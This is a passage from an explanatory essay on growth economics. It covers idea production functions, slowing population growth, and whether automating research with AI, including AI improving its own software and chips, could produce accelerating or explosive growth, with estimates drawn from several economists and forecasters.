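Schooling cannot make up for slower population growth indefinitely, though. Suppose each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive. Someone with twenty years of schooling is then about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none, but if the next generation also gets twenty years, there is no further gain. For the gains to continue, children whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school. Jones (2022) finds essentially no evidence that they do in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*.

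### Why growth held steady

After the loop broke, growth continued only because the number of researchers kept rising. Population was still growing, and a larger share of people went into research. Under semi-endogenous growth, the growth rate of technology then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by about 1.3 per cent a year.

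With β at 3, each 1 per cent improvement in technology makes the next one about 3 per cent harder. When technology grows by 1.3 per cent a year, progress gets 4 per cent harder each year, and increasing research effort by 4 per cent a year is just enough to maintain that growth. If lucky discoveries doubled growth to 2.7 per cent, progress would get 8 per cent harder each year, and Jones's formula for the speed of adjustment implies that half of the extra growth would disappear in about ten years. Growth below 1.3 per cent would recover in the same way.

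These round numbers are close to the American figures. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) puts annual growth at 4.2 per cent for research effort and 1.61 per cent for ideas, which gives a ratio of 0.38.

Growth doesn't have to settle this smoothly. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which old knowledge also becomes obsolete. If existing knowledge makes new discoveries hard enough, research can fail to replace what is lost. The stock of useful knowledge then shrinks, which makes discoveries easier again, and the economy may alternate between periods of high and low innovation. Long-run growth in the model still depends on population. The complicated cycles come from numbers chosen as a stress test, not to match a real economy.

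### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The explanation for steady growth depends on β being well above zero. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by comparing progress in various industries and products with the research effort behind it. Their best-known example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to the 2010s, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year. By the end, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. If ideas had not become harder to find, this increase in research effort would have made the growth *rate* about 18 times higher.

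Jones's review gives estimates of β from this work. The last column below shows how much research effort it takes to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate after it doubles, assuming λ = 1.

| Technology | β | Research effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | about 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| US economy as a whole | about 3 | 8 times as much |
| Corn and soybeans | about 6 or 7 | 64 to 128 times as much |

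Chips have the lowest β of the technologies in Jones's review, even though they are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Research effort had to rise 18-fold only because chip density doubled about 21 times.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on Bloom and colleagues' work, questions whether "harder" is the right word. After 25 doublings in chip density, the next doubling adds about 32 million times as many transistors as the first did, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more researchers. The objection is fair for chips, because each researcher now adds far more transistors than in the 1970s. It works less well for the economy as a whole, where a β of 3 means that even equal absolute steps in productivity now take more research than before.

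The pattern extends beyond chips. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews these findings alongside evidence from other papers, and describes how the same technological improvement takes increasing research effort across varied fields.

In Kremer's model, running out of easy discoveries could have ended the acceleration even if families had stayed large, if β had reached 3. The modern estimate for the US economy is about 3, so this explanation is worth taking seriously. But the threshold of 3 assumes a land share of one third, which is generous. With a share of one fifth, β would have to reach 5. The modern estimate also covers only the period since the 1930s. If β had always been high enough to stop the acceleration, it would be hard to explain why growth accelerated in the first place.

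Running out of easy discoveries also doesn't explain why birth rates fell while incomes were rising. The loop broke because families became smaller. Growth then settled at such a modest rate probably because new ideas had become harder to find.

### Where the 2 per cent came from

Population growth accounts for surprisingly little of modern American growth. Jones divides the yearly growth of US income per person since the 1950s into these parts:

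| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More research relative to the size of the economy | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The better use of talent came partly from removing barriers that kept people out of skilled jobs. Sandra Day O'Connor, later the first woman on the US Supreme Court, graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952, and the only private-sector job she could get was as a legal secretary. White men made up 94 per cent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960, and 60 per cent in 2010.

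Every source of growth in the table except population growth has a limit. People can't spend ever more years in school, and the whole workforce can't become researchers. Jones therefore thinks the lasting part of growth may be only about 0.3 per cent a year, although he warns that the contribution of research is less certain than the table makes it look. On this view, the steady 2 per cent growth of the past came from a series of temporary gains that the country could not repeat indefinitely.

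The theory does not explain why these gains added up to roughly the same growth rate for 150 years. Jones suggests that the arrival of a major technology every few decades, such as electricity or the semiconductor, may have kept growth from slowing earlier.

The acceleration ended before the early 1970s, when productivity growth fell in many rich countries around the time of the first oil shock. Growth in the leading economies had stopped speeding up by about 1900, and world population growth had also peaked before the 1970s slowdown. The slowdown may explain why growth dropped below its post-war rate. Some people date the end of rapid progress to it, and the events are easy to confuse on a graph of world output because output takes about twenty years to double.

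A later slowdown fits the theory better. US TFP growth in private business fell from 1.1 per cent a year before 2003 to 0.6 per cent afterwards. At about the same time, growth in the number of American researchers fell from 3.2 to 2.1 per cent a year. With λ/β at one third, this second fall would eventually lower technological growth by almost 0.4 percentage points, close to the 0.5-point fall in TFP growth. The match is only suggestive, since the United States also uses ideas from other countries and the effect should take years to appear. But growth in research employment also slowed in Japan and the European Union.

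### What happens if population shrinks?

Population growth, the one source of economic growth without a ceiling, is now slowing. The United Nations (2024) expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and one person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman. Jones's paper on population decline, using figures from 2019, gives 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain.

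In Jones's models, incomes would still rise without limit if the population stayed constant, but they would level off if it kept shrinking. If the population falls by 1 per cent a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's level. With λ = 1, β = 3 and technology initially growing by 1 per cent a year, that research eventually raises income per person by about 60 per cent. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2, the gain is about 90 per cent. Jones calls this outcome, in which incomes stagnate while the population dwindles, the "Empty Planet".

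Raising the birth rate later might not be enough to avoid it. In the version of the model where people choose how many children to have, a society that lets its population shrink for too long can reach a point where even the policy that is best for its members from then on leads to further decline.

Jones presents this as a possibility that economists had neglected, not a forecast. Groups with large families could become a bigger share of the population. In Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, for example, women have more than seven children on average. Medicine could lower death rates so far that population grows despite small families. Or AI could produce enough new ideas to keep living standards rising with fewer people.

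## Could AI do the work that population growth once did?

Population growth used to turn extra output into more researchers, though slowly and unintentionally. AI could do the same through ordinary purchases. A company that earns more can buy more chips to run more copies of an AI system that does research. The ideas those copies find can raise output, which pays for more chips. The Slate Star Codex essay describes this as converting money into researchers again.

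This loop could also run much faster than the old one, because a child takes about 25 years to become a researcher, while a new chip can run a copy of the best available AI on the day it arrives.

Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people invest part of their output in new ones. Labour was accumulable until about 1880. Davidson asks what would happen if Google announced robots that could do any human job for less money. Total labour would be the number of human workers plus robots. Investment could keep raising the number of robots, so labour would be accumulable again.

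### The simplest case

Today, investment in more machines can't keep growth going by itself, because machines need people to use them. A common formula for output is A · K^0.4 · L^0.6, where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. Under this formula, doubling capital alone raises output by only about 32 per cent. In Davidson's example, the first laptops make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use another.

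Now suppose AI and robots can do all the work. Capital replaces labour in the formula, and output becomes A · K, so doubling the machines doubles output. If society invests a share s of its output, capital grows at the rate s · A. This growth is exponential as long as technology stays the same, and the growth rate rises whenever technology improves. If technology improved by 1 per cent a year for reasons outside the model, the growth rate would double about every 70 years, so growth would accelerate but never become infinite.

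The acceleration is much stronger if the machines also do the research. Suppose society invests 24 per cent of its output and a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents a year, so capital grows by 8 per cent a year. If a fixed share of the machines does research, research effort also grows by 8 per cent a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, close to the estimate for the US economy, research effort must grow by 6 per cent a year to keep technology growing at 2 per cent, because ideas get harder to find. Research effort is growing 2 points faster than that, so technological progress speeds up.

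| Technology (start = 1) | Growth of capital | Growth of technology | Growth of output | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 16% | 4% | 20% | 25 |
| 4 | 32% | 8% | 40% | 37.5 |
| 8 | 64% | 16% | 80% | about 44 |
| Infinite | – | – | – | 50 |

This is a hyperbola, like the one for population. With a higher β, the formula would still reach infinity, but later. If β is 10, that happens after about 137 years instead of 50. The table leaves out wear and tear on machines, which would take several points off growth in the first row, and it starts from a world where no job needs a human.

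The effect on growth depends heavily on which jobs machines take over. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the economic models and found that automating all production would dramatically raise growth, even if humans still did the research. Automating research alone would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. The idea production function offers a possible reason. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and ideas got harder to find as quickly as they do in the US economy, the returns to research would be about one third, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating. AI systems doing research in most fields therefore need a growing supply of chips, which someone has to fund.

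### Davidson's report

Davidson developed this argument at length in a 2021 report, drawing on earlier economic models by Hanson and others. The report gives three reasons to think gross world product could grow by more than 30 per cent a year at some point before 2100.

One argument is historical. The ideas feedback loop produced accelerating growth when more output led to more people, so a loop in which more output leads to more AI systems should, by default, do the same. Another argument comes from models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century. These models don't use ancient population figures, yet most of them predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough. In many of them, the replacement needn't be perfect, as long as some number of machines, perhaps a very large one, could make up for any missing worker.

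Davidson's remaining reason is our ignorance about what drives growth. Even someone who trusts none of the models knows that growth has risen a great deal over history, and 120 years of steady growth is weak evidence that it will never rise again. Davidson also found that economists have trouble explaining why growth has been steady, because in most models of self-sustaining growth the rate stays constant only if certain conditions hold exactly. A 2020 model by Peretto avoids this problem because new firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly, which offsets the gains that would otherwise speed up growth. But the model also implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, and that banning new firms would make output go to infinity.

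Most economists would have disagreed with Davidson's conclusion. In the survey the report relies on, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1 per cent. The survey included only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't mention AI, so it is probably weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could do all human work.

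The report also answers more specific objections. Growth of 30 per cent would be unprecedented, but so was growth of 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent around 1900. Ideas are getting harder to find, but the models already include this, as in the table above. The economist William Nordhaus had looked for early signs of explosive growth in economic statistics and found none. Davidson accepted that as a reason to doubt that it would arrive within about twenty years of 2021. Davidson was also partly convinced that a few essential tasks might resist automation, and that regulation, slow experiments or scarce materials might hold the economy back, but thought there was less than a one in two chance that such limits would keep growth below 30 per cent.

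Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at more than 10 per cent. This combines a more than 30 per cent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would be developed in time with a more than one in three chance of explosive growth if it was. The first estimate dates from before ChatGPT and now looks low. If it were 90 per cent and the second stayed the same, the overall chance would be about 30 per cent, and most of the remaining doubt would be about the economy rather than AI. Without such AI, Davidson expected growth to slow as population growth declines.

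### Several industries that help one another

In Davidson's scenario, robots replace everyone at once, but real automation is uneven, and AI companies are starting with their own research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models this kind of automation. It divides research into sectors and links them in a network, so that a discovery or a newly automated task in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AIs that do software research.

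Two kinds of feedback work against diminishing returns in this model. In the technological loop, advances in one research sector speed up research in another, as with software and chips. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither is strong enough alone.

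A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the amount of AI research depends on software quality, chip quality and the number of chips, so that doubling any one of them doubles research effort. Suppose also that each doubling of cumulative research improves software by 0.5 of a doubling and chip design by 0.3, while the extra output pays for 0.3 of a doubling in the number of chips. If only software improves, each doubling of cumulative research adds 0.5 doublings of research effort, so progress fades. Better chip design raises the total to 0.8, and progress still fades. The purchased chips raise it to 1.1, and progress accelerates.

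Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* offers rough odds for similar loops, based on judgement and on then-unpublished mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the paper's four authors. It gives about a 50 per cent chance that better software could sustain acceleration alone, about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for producing more chips. Chip production probably gets the highest odds because a second factory can make as many chips as the first without any new ideas.

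Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. If AI takes over all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. This result depends on several assumptions.

The six years begin once AI does all software research, so the result does not predict when that will happen. The simulation also relies on past trends in AI progress being a good guide to what further research will yield. Those trends are hard to measure. Tadepalli notes that estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient differ by a factor of ten.

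The effect of automating 5 per cent of tasks depends on whether the work that AI can't do limits the rest. In Tadepalli's own model of AI research, the tasks complement one another, so automating only some of them yields a limited gain. Even unlimited AI labour on 5 per cent of the tasks would raise research output by at most about 14 per cent. On half of the tasks, it would raise output up to sixfold, and on 90 per cent, up to about 370-fold. If other industries work like this, automation that stopped at 5 per cent would contribute little. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as AI keeps taking over further tasks quickly enough, so the speed of automation matters at least as much as the share it starts from.

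### A century of progress in a decade

Technological progress could speed up greatly without a runaway feedback loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a simpler argument based on how quickly the supply of AI research labour is growing. They measure that supply by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work remotely.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of AI researchers the world could run is growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of given quality falls about tenfold. As evidence for the falling cost, it compares GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) in late 2022, with a better model that was available less than three years later for about $0.04. The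 number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year, so 25-fold growth, an increase of 2,400 per cent, is about 600 times as fast.

While AI does only a little research, its growth hardly affects the total. But if AI research grew 25-fold a year, it would go from a hundredth of the amount humans do to an equal amount in less than a year and a half. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this point parity and think it likely within two decades. They then consider the ten years after it.

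| Yearly multiplication | Recent trend | Slower scenario | Faster scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and quality of AI models | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Computing available to run them | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| AI research effort | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Human researchers | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| AI research effort over ten years | – | about 10 million | about 100 trillion |

The slower scenario assumes that companies can no longer increase the computing power they use for training, and that AI does not set off a software feedback loop.

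To estimate how much research effort a century of progress in a decade would take, they use the idea production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which they take from Bloom and colleagues. When the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. Over a century, that multiplies technology by about 3.5.

Making the same progress in ten years means going ten times as fast. Because researchers duplicate one another's work, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold (10 to the power of 1/0.75). Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly as before, so effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold (21.5 × 29).

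A sudden jump in effort is unrealistic, and a gradual increase has to be larger. If effort grows at a constant rate from its present level, it has to multiply by about 2.2 every year, or roughly 2,700-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a somewhat lower figure of one doubling a year. Both are far smaller than the ten-million-fold increase in the slower scenario. That increase would improve technology about 33-fold in ten years, as much as 280 years of progress at the usual rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse report a larger gain of about 50-fold, or more than 300 years of progress, but solving the same equation continuously gives the lower figures.

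The need for laboratories, equipment and slow experiments is expected to hold progress back. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests giving thinking a weight of 70 per cent in research and physical inputs 30 per cent. With those weights, the slower scenario would still produce about 170 years of progress in the decade even if physical inputs didn't grow at all.

The calculation's margin is large enough that errors in the growth rates hardly matter. Its weakness is that it applies one formula over such a wide range. Bloom and colleagues estimated β from ninety years in which the world's research effort rose about 20-fold, and the value of λ is partly an assumption. The slower scenario uses the same β and λ for a ten-million-fold increase in ten years.

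### Would more AI researchers count as more researchers?

The formula treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and the formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he would. The same problem applies to AI systems, because if one copy cannot choose a promising research question, a million copies may not be able to either. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid part of this objection by starting at parity, where AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. But this makes parity a demanding condition, which cheaper copies of today's systems would not meet.

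Adding researchers, even excellent ones, may speed up progress only so much. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to lower the cost of each robot a factory makes. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds that each depend on the last. The standard formula has no such limit. Enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even if λ is set below 1 so that each extra researcher contributes less.

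Trammell proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing and combining their work. Such means include software that coordinates teams of AI agents and an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once. If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

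MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a harsher formula of their own, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount to the speed of progress. In one respect this formula is more favorable to rapid progress, because it assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. It gives about 70 years of progress in a decade in their slower scenario and about 130 in the faster one. The claim of a full century in a decade therefore depends on how well very large numbers of AI researchers can work together. A large speed-up is easier to defend, because doubling the rate of progress takes only about 2.5 times as much effort under the standard formula and 3.8 times under the logarithmic one.

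AI researchers also differ from human ones in ways that could make the formula too pessimistic. Economists infer some of the duplication in human research from the diminishing returns from adding researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute about half of this apparent effect to falling average ability, because the most talented people become researchers first. The millionth copy of an AI system is as able as the first. Copies can also share code and experimental records without years of training, and, as Trammell points out, they won't leave to found a competitor.

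But identical copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes and have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI systems are much less varied than a human team of the same size, although developers may eventually be able to change that.

Nobody knows how these differences balance out, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise it.

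## Could AI that improves AI set off an acceleration by itself?

The software feedback loop is the fastest way AI could speed up its own development. Better algorithms and training data produce AI systems that are better at research, and those systems find further improvements that run on the same chips. A chip factory takes years to build, but a company can use an improved model to help develop the next one almost immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match top researchers, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least several million of them on the computing power it has now, compared with the thousands of researchers such companies employ today. This assumes that each system needs as much computing power to run as today's systems do.

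The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that it may not. Fully automating AI research would probably cause a jump in the speed of AI progress, because there would suddenly be many more researchers. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on how quickly improvements became harder to find.

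### Why full automation may not be enough

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough improvements to run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so after two months there are two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though no human is involved.

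Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, just over 1.1 months and so on, for a total of 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both examples, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the one before.

The idea production function gives the same result. If research effort is proportional to A, the level of AI software, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If β = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last when λ = 0.6, and 1.07 times as long when λ = 0.4.

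| Improvement in software | λ = 0.6: time taken | λ = 0.6: next doubling | λ = 0.4: time taken | λ = 0.4: next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 6 months | 0 | 6 months |
| About 1,000-fold | 3.7 years | 3 months | 7 years | 12 months |
| About 1 million-fold | 5.6 years | 6 weeks | 21 years | 24 months |
| Infinite | 7.5 years | 0 | never | – |

The two paths end very differently, but it would be hard to tell early on which one AI was following, because the first eightfold improvement takes about 17 months on one and 19 on the other.

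Progress can be very fast for a while even as it slows down. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the returns to research (λ/β) are only 0.7 but the first doubling after full automation takes a month. AI software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

### What past research suggests

Before AI does all the work, researchers can estimate the returns to research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, which is between their figures of about eight months for training language models and about four for running them. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than the research workforce was growing, which would put the returns above 1.

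Their estimates run from 1 to 4, according to Tadepalli. Forethought gives their range as 0.5 to 2 after allowing for the limited computing power available for experiments. That adjustment matters, because it makes a slowdown possible. Tadepalli also compares estimates from particular fields, including a new one for the efficiency of running AI models:

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
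| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. The figures for language models and computer vision come from 2025 work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by counting published authors. This is a rough measure. For example, if they defined a field too narrowly, they would miss people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.

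Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to work out how fast progress could become. Across three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

The calculation assumes that nothing else limits AI progress, and its value of λ looks too high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would produce 2.6 times as many ideas, but because some work would be duplicated, it should produce less than twice as many. With λ = 1 and the same returns to research, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. That is still very fast, so the main uncertainty is whether the returns would stay above 1.

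### Better chips and more of them

AI could also improve its own hardware. Forethought estimates the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50 per cent from the software loop alone, about 75 per cent with better chip technology, and 90 per cent with chip production as well. These figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

Measured returns are much higher for chips than for software. Forethought starts from a figure of about 5, which agrees with the β of 0.2 that Jones gives for chips. It reduces this to 3 by counting only the thinking that goes into chip research, which it takes to be 60 per cent of the inputs. It then doubles the result, because better chips let companies train more capable models as well as run more copies, and lowers it to about 4 because the easiest improvements will run out. The odds for chip technology alone are still only 65 per cent, probably in part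 because some experts think today's kind of chip is close to its fundamental limits.

If robots can build factories and more robots, the returns from chip production would be about 1 even without better technology, and any improvement in the robots would raise those returns.

The hardware loops are slower, though. For example, Ord says that replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades. These loops therefore make an eventual acceleration more likely, but add little to the chance of a sudden one.

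### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Most of these estimates concern a future in which AI does all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They break it into three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and acceleration sustains itself if their product is above 1:

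returns to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to better algorithms > 1

Because the elasticities are multiplied, a single low one can stop the acceleration. If two of them were 2 and 1 but the third was 0.4, the product would be only 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. With returns of 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly. Each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by roughly 15 per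 cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On this calculation, the loop would be strong enough if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain appears to have been smaller than 15 per cent per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. An average of 15 per cent would have required a more than ninefold gain.

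Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. A twofold gain would work out to only about 4 per cent per point. Research as a whole speeds up even less, because it also depends on computing power. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones, so the loop could be closer to sustaining itself than the average suggests.

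The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. If the returns to research were 1.9, as in the estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. If the returns were 0.8, as in computer chess, it would rise to about 19 per cent. The calculation gives some reason to think that AI progress had not become self-sustaining by mid-2026, but it can't show how far it was from becoming so.

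### Narrow and broad capabilities

An acceleration might also be confined to a small part of what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper without getting much better at managing a hospital.

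The difference probably depends on how easily AI can check its work. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see within hours whether the result is better. Much of mathematics and programming also allows quick, reliable checks. In biology, a check may require a slow, expensive experiment whose result is hard to interpret. If broad capabilities depend on data from such experiments, they could improve slowly while algorithms improve faster and faster.

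Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to come first. It might not stay narrow, since an AI system working only to improve test scores could discover a way for models to learn new skills from very few examples. But if AI research sped up only on tasks that are easy to check, that would be weaker evidence that technology in general will speed up too.

Even the narrow acceleration could stall if AI improved only some of the algorithms that AI development depends on. Suppose training requires two procedures that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. Training would still need just over half as much computing power, so overall efficiency would not quite double. Further work on the same procedure would achieve almost nothing. Other algorithms have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of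 a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

### Scarce computing power

AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments as well as to run. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the number of such systems grew a thousandfold and the stock of chips stayed the same, each would have a thousandth as much computing for experiments.

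Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Careful researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from each one. An intelligence explosion requires thinking to replace computing fairly easily. If the two had to grow together, a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop the acceleration, however many researchers there were.

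Suppose, as a middle case, that doubling both thinking and computing doubles research effort, but doubling thinking alone raises it by only 41 per cent. This halves the effective λ. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, λ would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well thinking replaces computing from how AI companies' use of each varied with its price, but the results were inconclusive. Much depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

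More efficient algorithms wouldn't automatically solve this problem. Suppose a company has enough chips to run a hundred experiments, each a hundredth the size of its largest training run. Better algorithms let every experiment achieve more, but they also let the company train a more advanced model on the same chips. If experiments must still be a hundredth the size of the largest run to be useful, the company can still run only a hundred. But small experiments can already predict some results at much larger scales, and AI researchers might make these predictions more reliable.

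Past gains in efficiency may also have depended on growing computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI models with and without particular innovations to see where those gains had come from. Of the 6,930-fold gain they could account for between 2012 and 2023, all but about 2.6-fold came from changes whose benefits depend on scale, as Tadepalli reports. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, helps large models much more than small ones.

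Probably the most serious problem with the measured returns to research is that they come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, while the software loop is supposed to work without such growth. Chan and colleagues think this makes the estimates too high, but they also mention a bias in the other direction, because most estimates omit improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools.

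### Too many researchers at once

Extra chips let AI researchers run more experiments at once, but they don't make each experiment finish sooner. Trammell describes this and other limits on dividing up research, which weaken the usual argument from past data. In Trammell's model, returns to research below 1 still rule out an explosion with a fixed number of chips, but returns above 1 no longer show that one will happen, because coordination would also have to keep improving as the number of researchers grew.

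### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, separates two kinds of progress that most earlier models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI can achieve on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

If only AI's efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress. If only its capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but it has to spread the same computing power across all of them. The long-run pace therefore depends on whichever improves more slowly.

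The model's result depends on how quickly the share of research left to humans is shrinking, and doesn't require AI to take over all of it. Tadepalli estimates this speed from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The tests measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that leading models complete in half of their attempts has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about research work, each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that previously needed people. The calculation counts only the part of this progress that came from software, which is about half.

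The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both are above 1, though efficiency is only just above, and either could be below 1 given the quality of the data. When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, progress accelerated in 49 per cent of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the range of inputs reflects disagreement between noisy sources.

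Efficiency was usually the obstacle, with lower returns than the other kind of progress in 80 per cent of the runs. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains, but it accelerated in 85 per cent of the runs in the fastest fifth. Measuring how quickly a fixed level of AI performance is getting cheaper to run would therefore do more to settle whether progress will accelerate than measuring anything else in the model.

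The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle to an explosion. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will become much better than any human at choosing what to research, which could make an explosion more likely.

### How long each round takes

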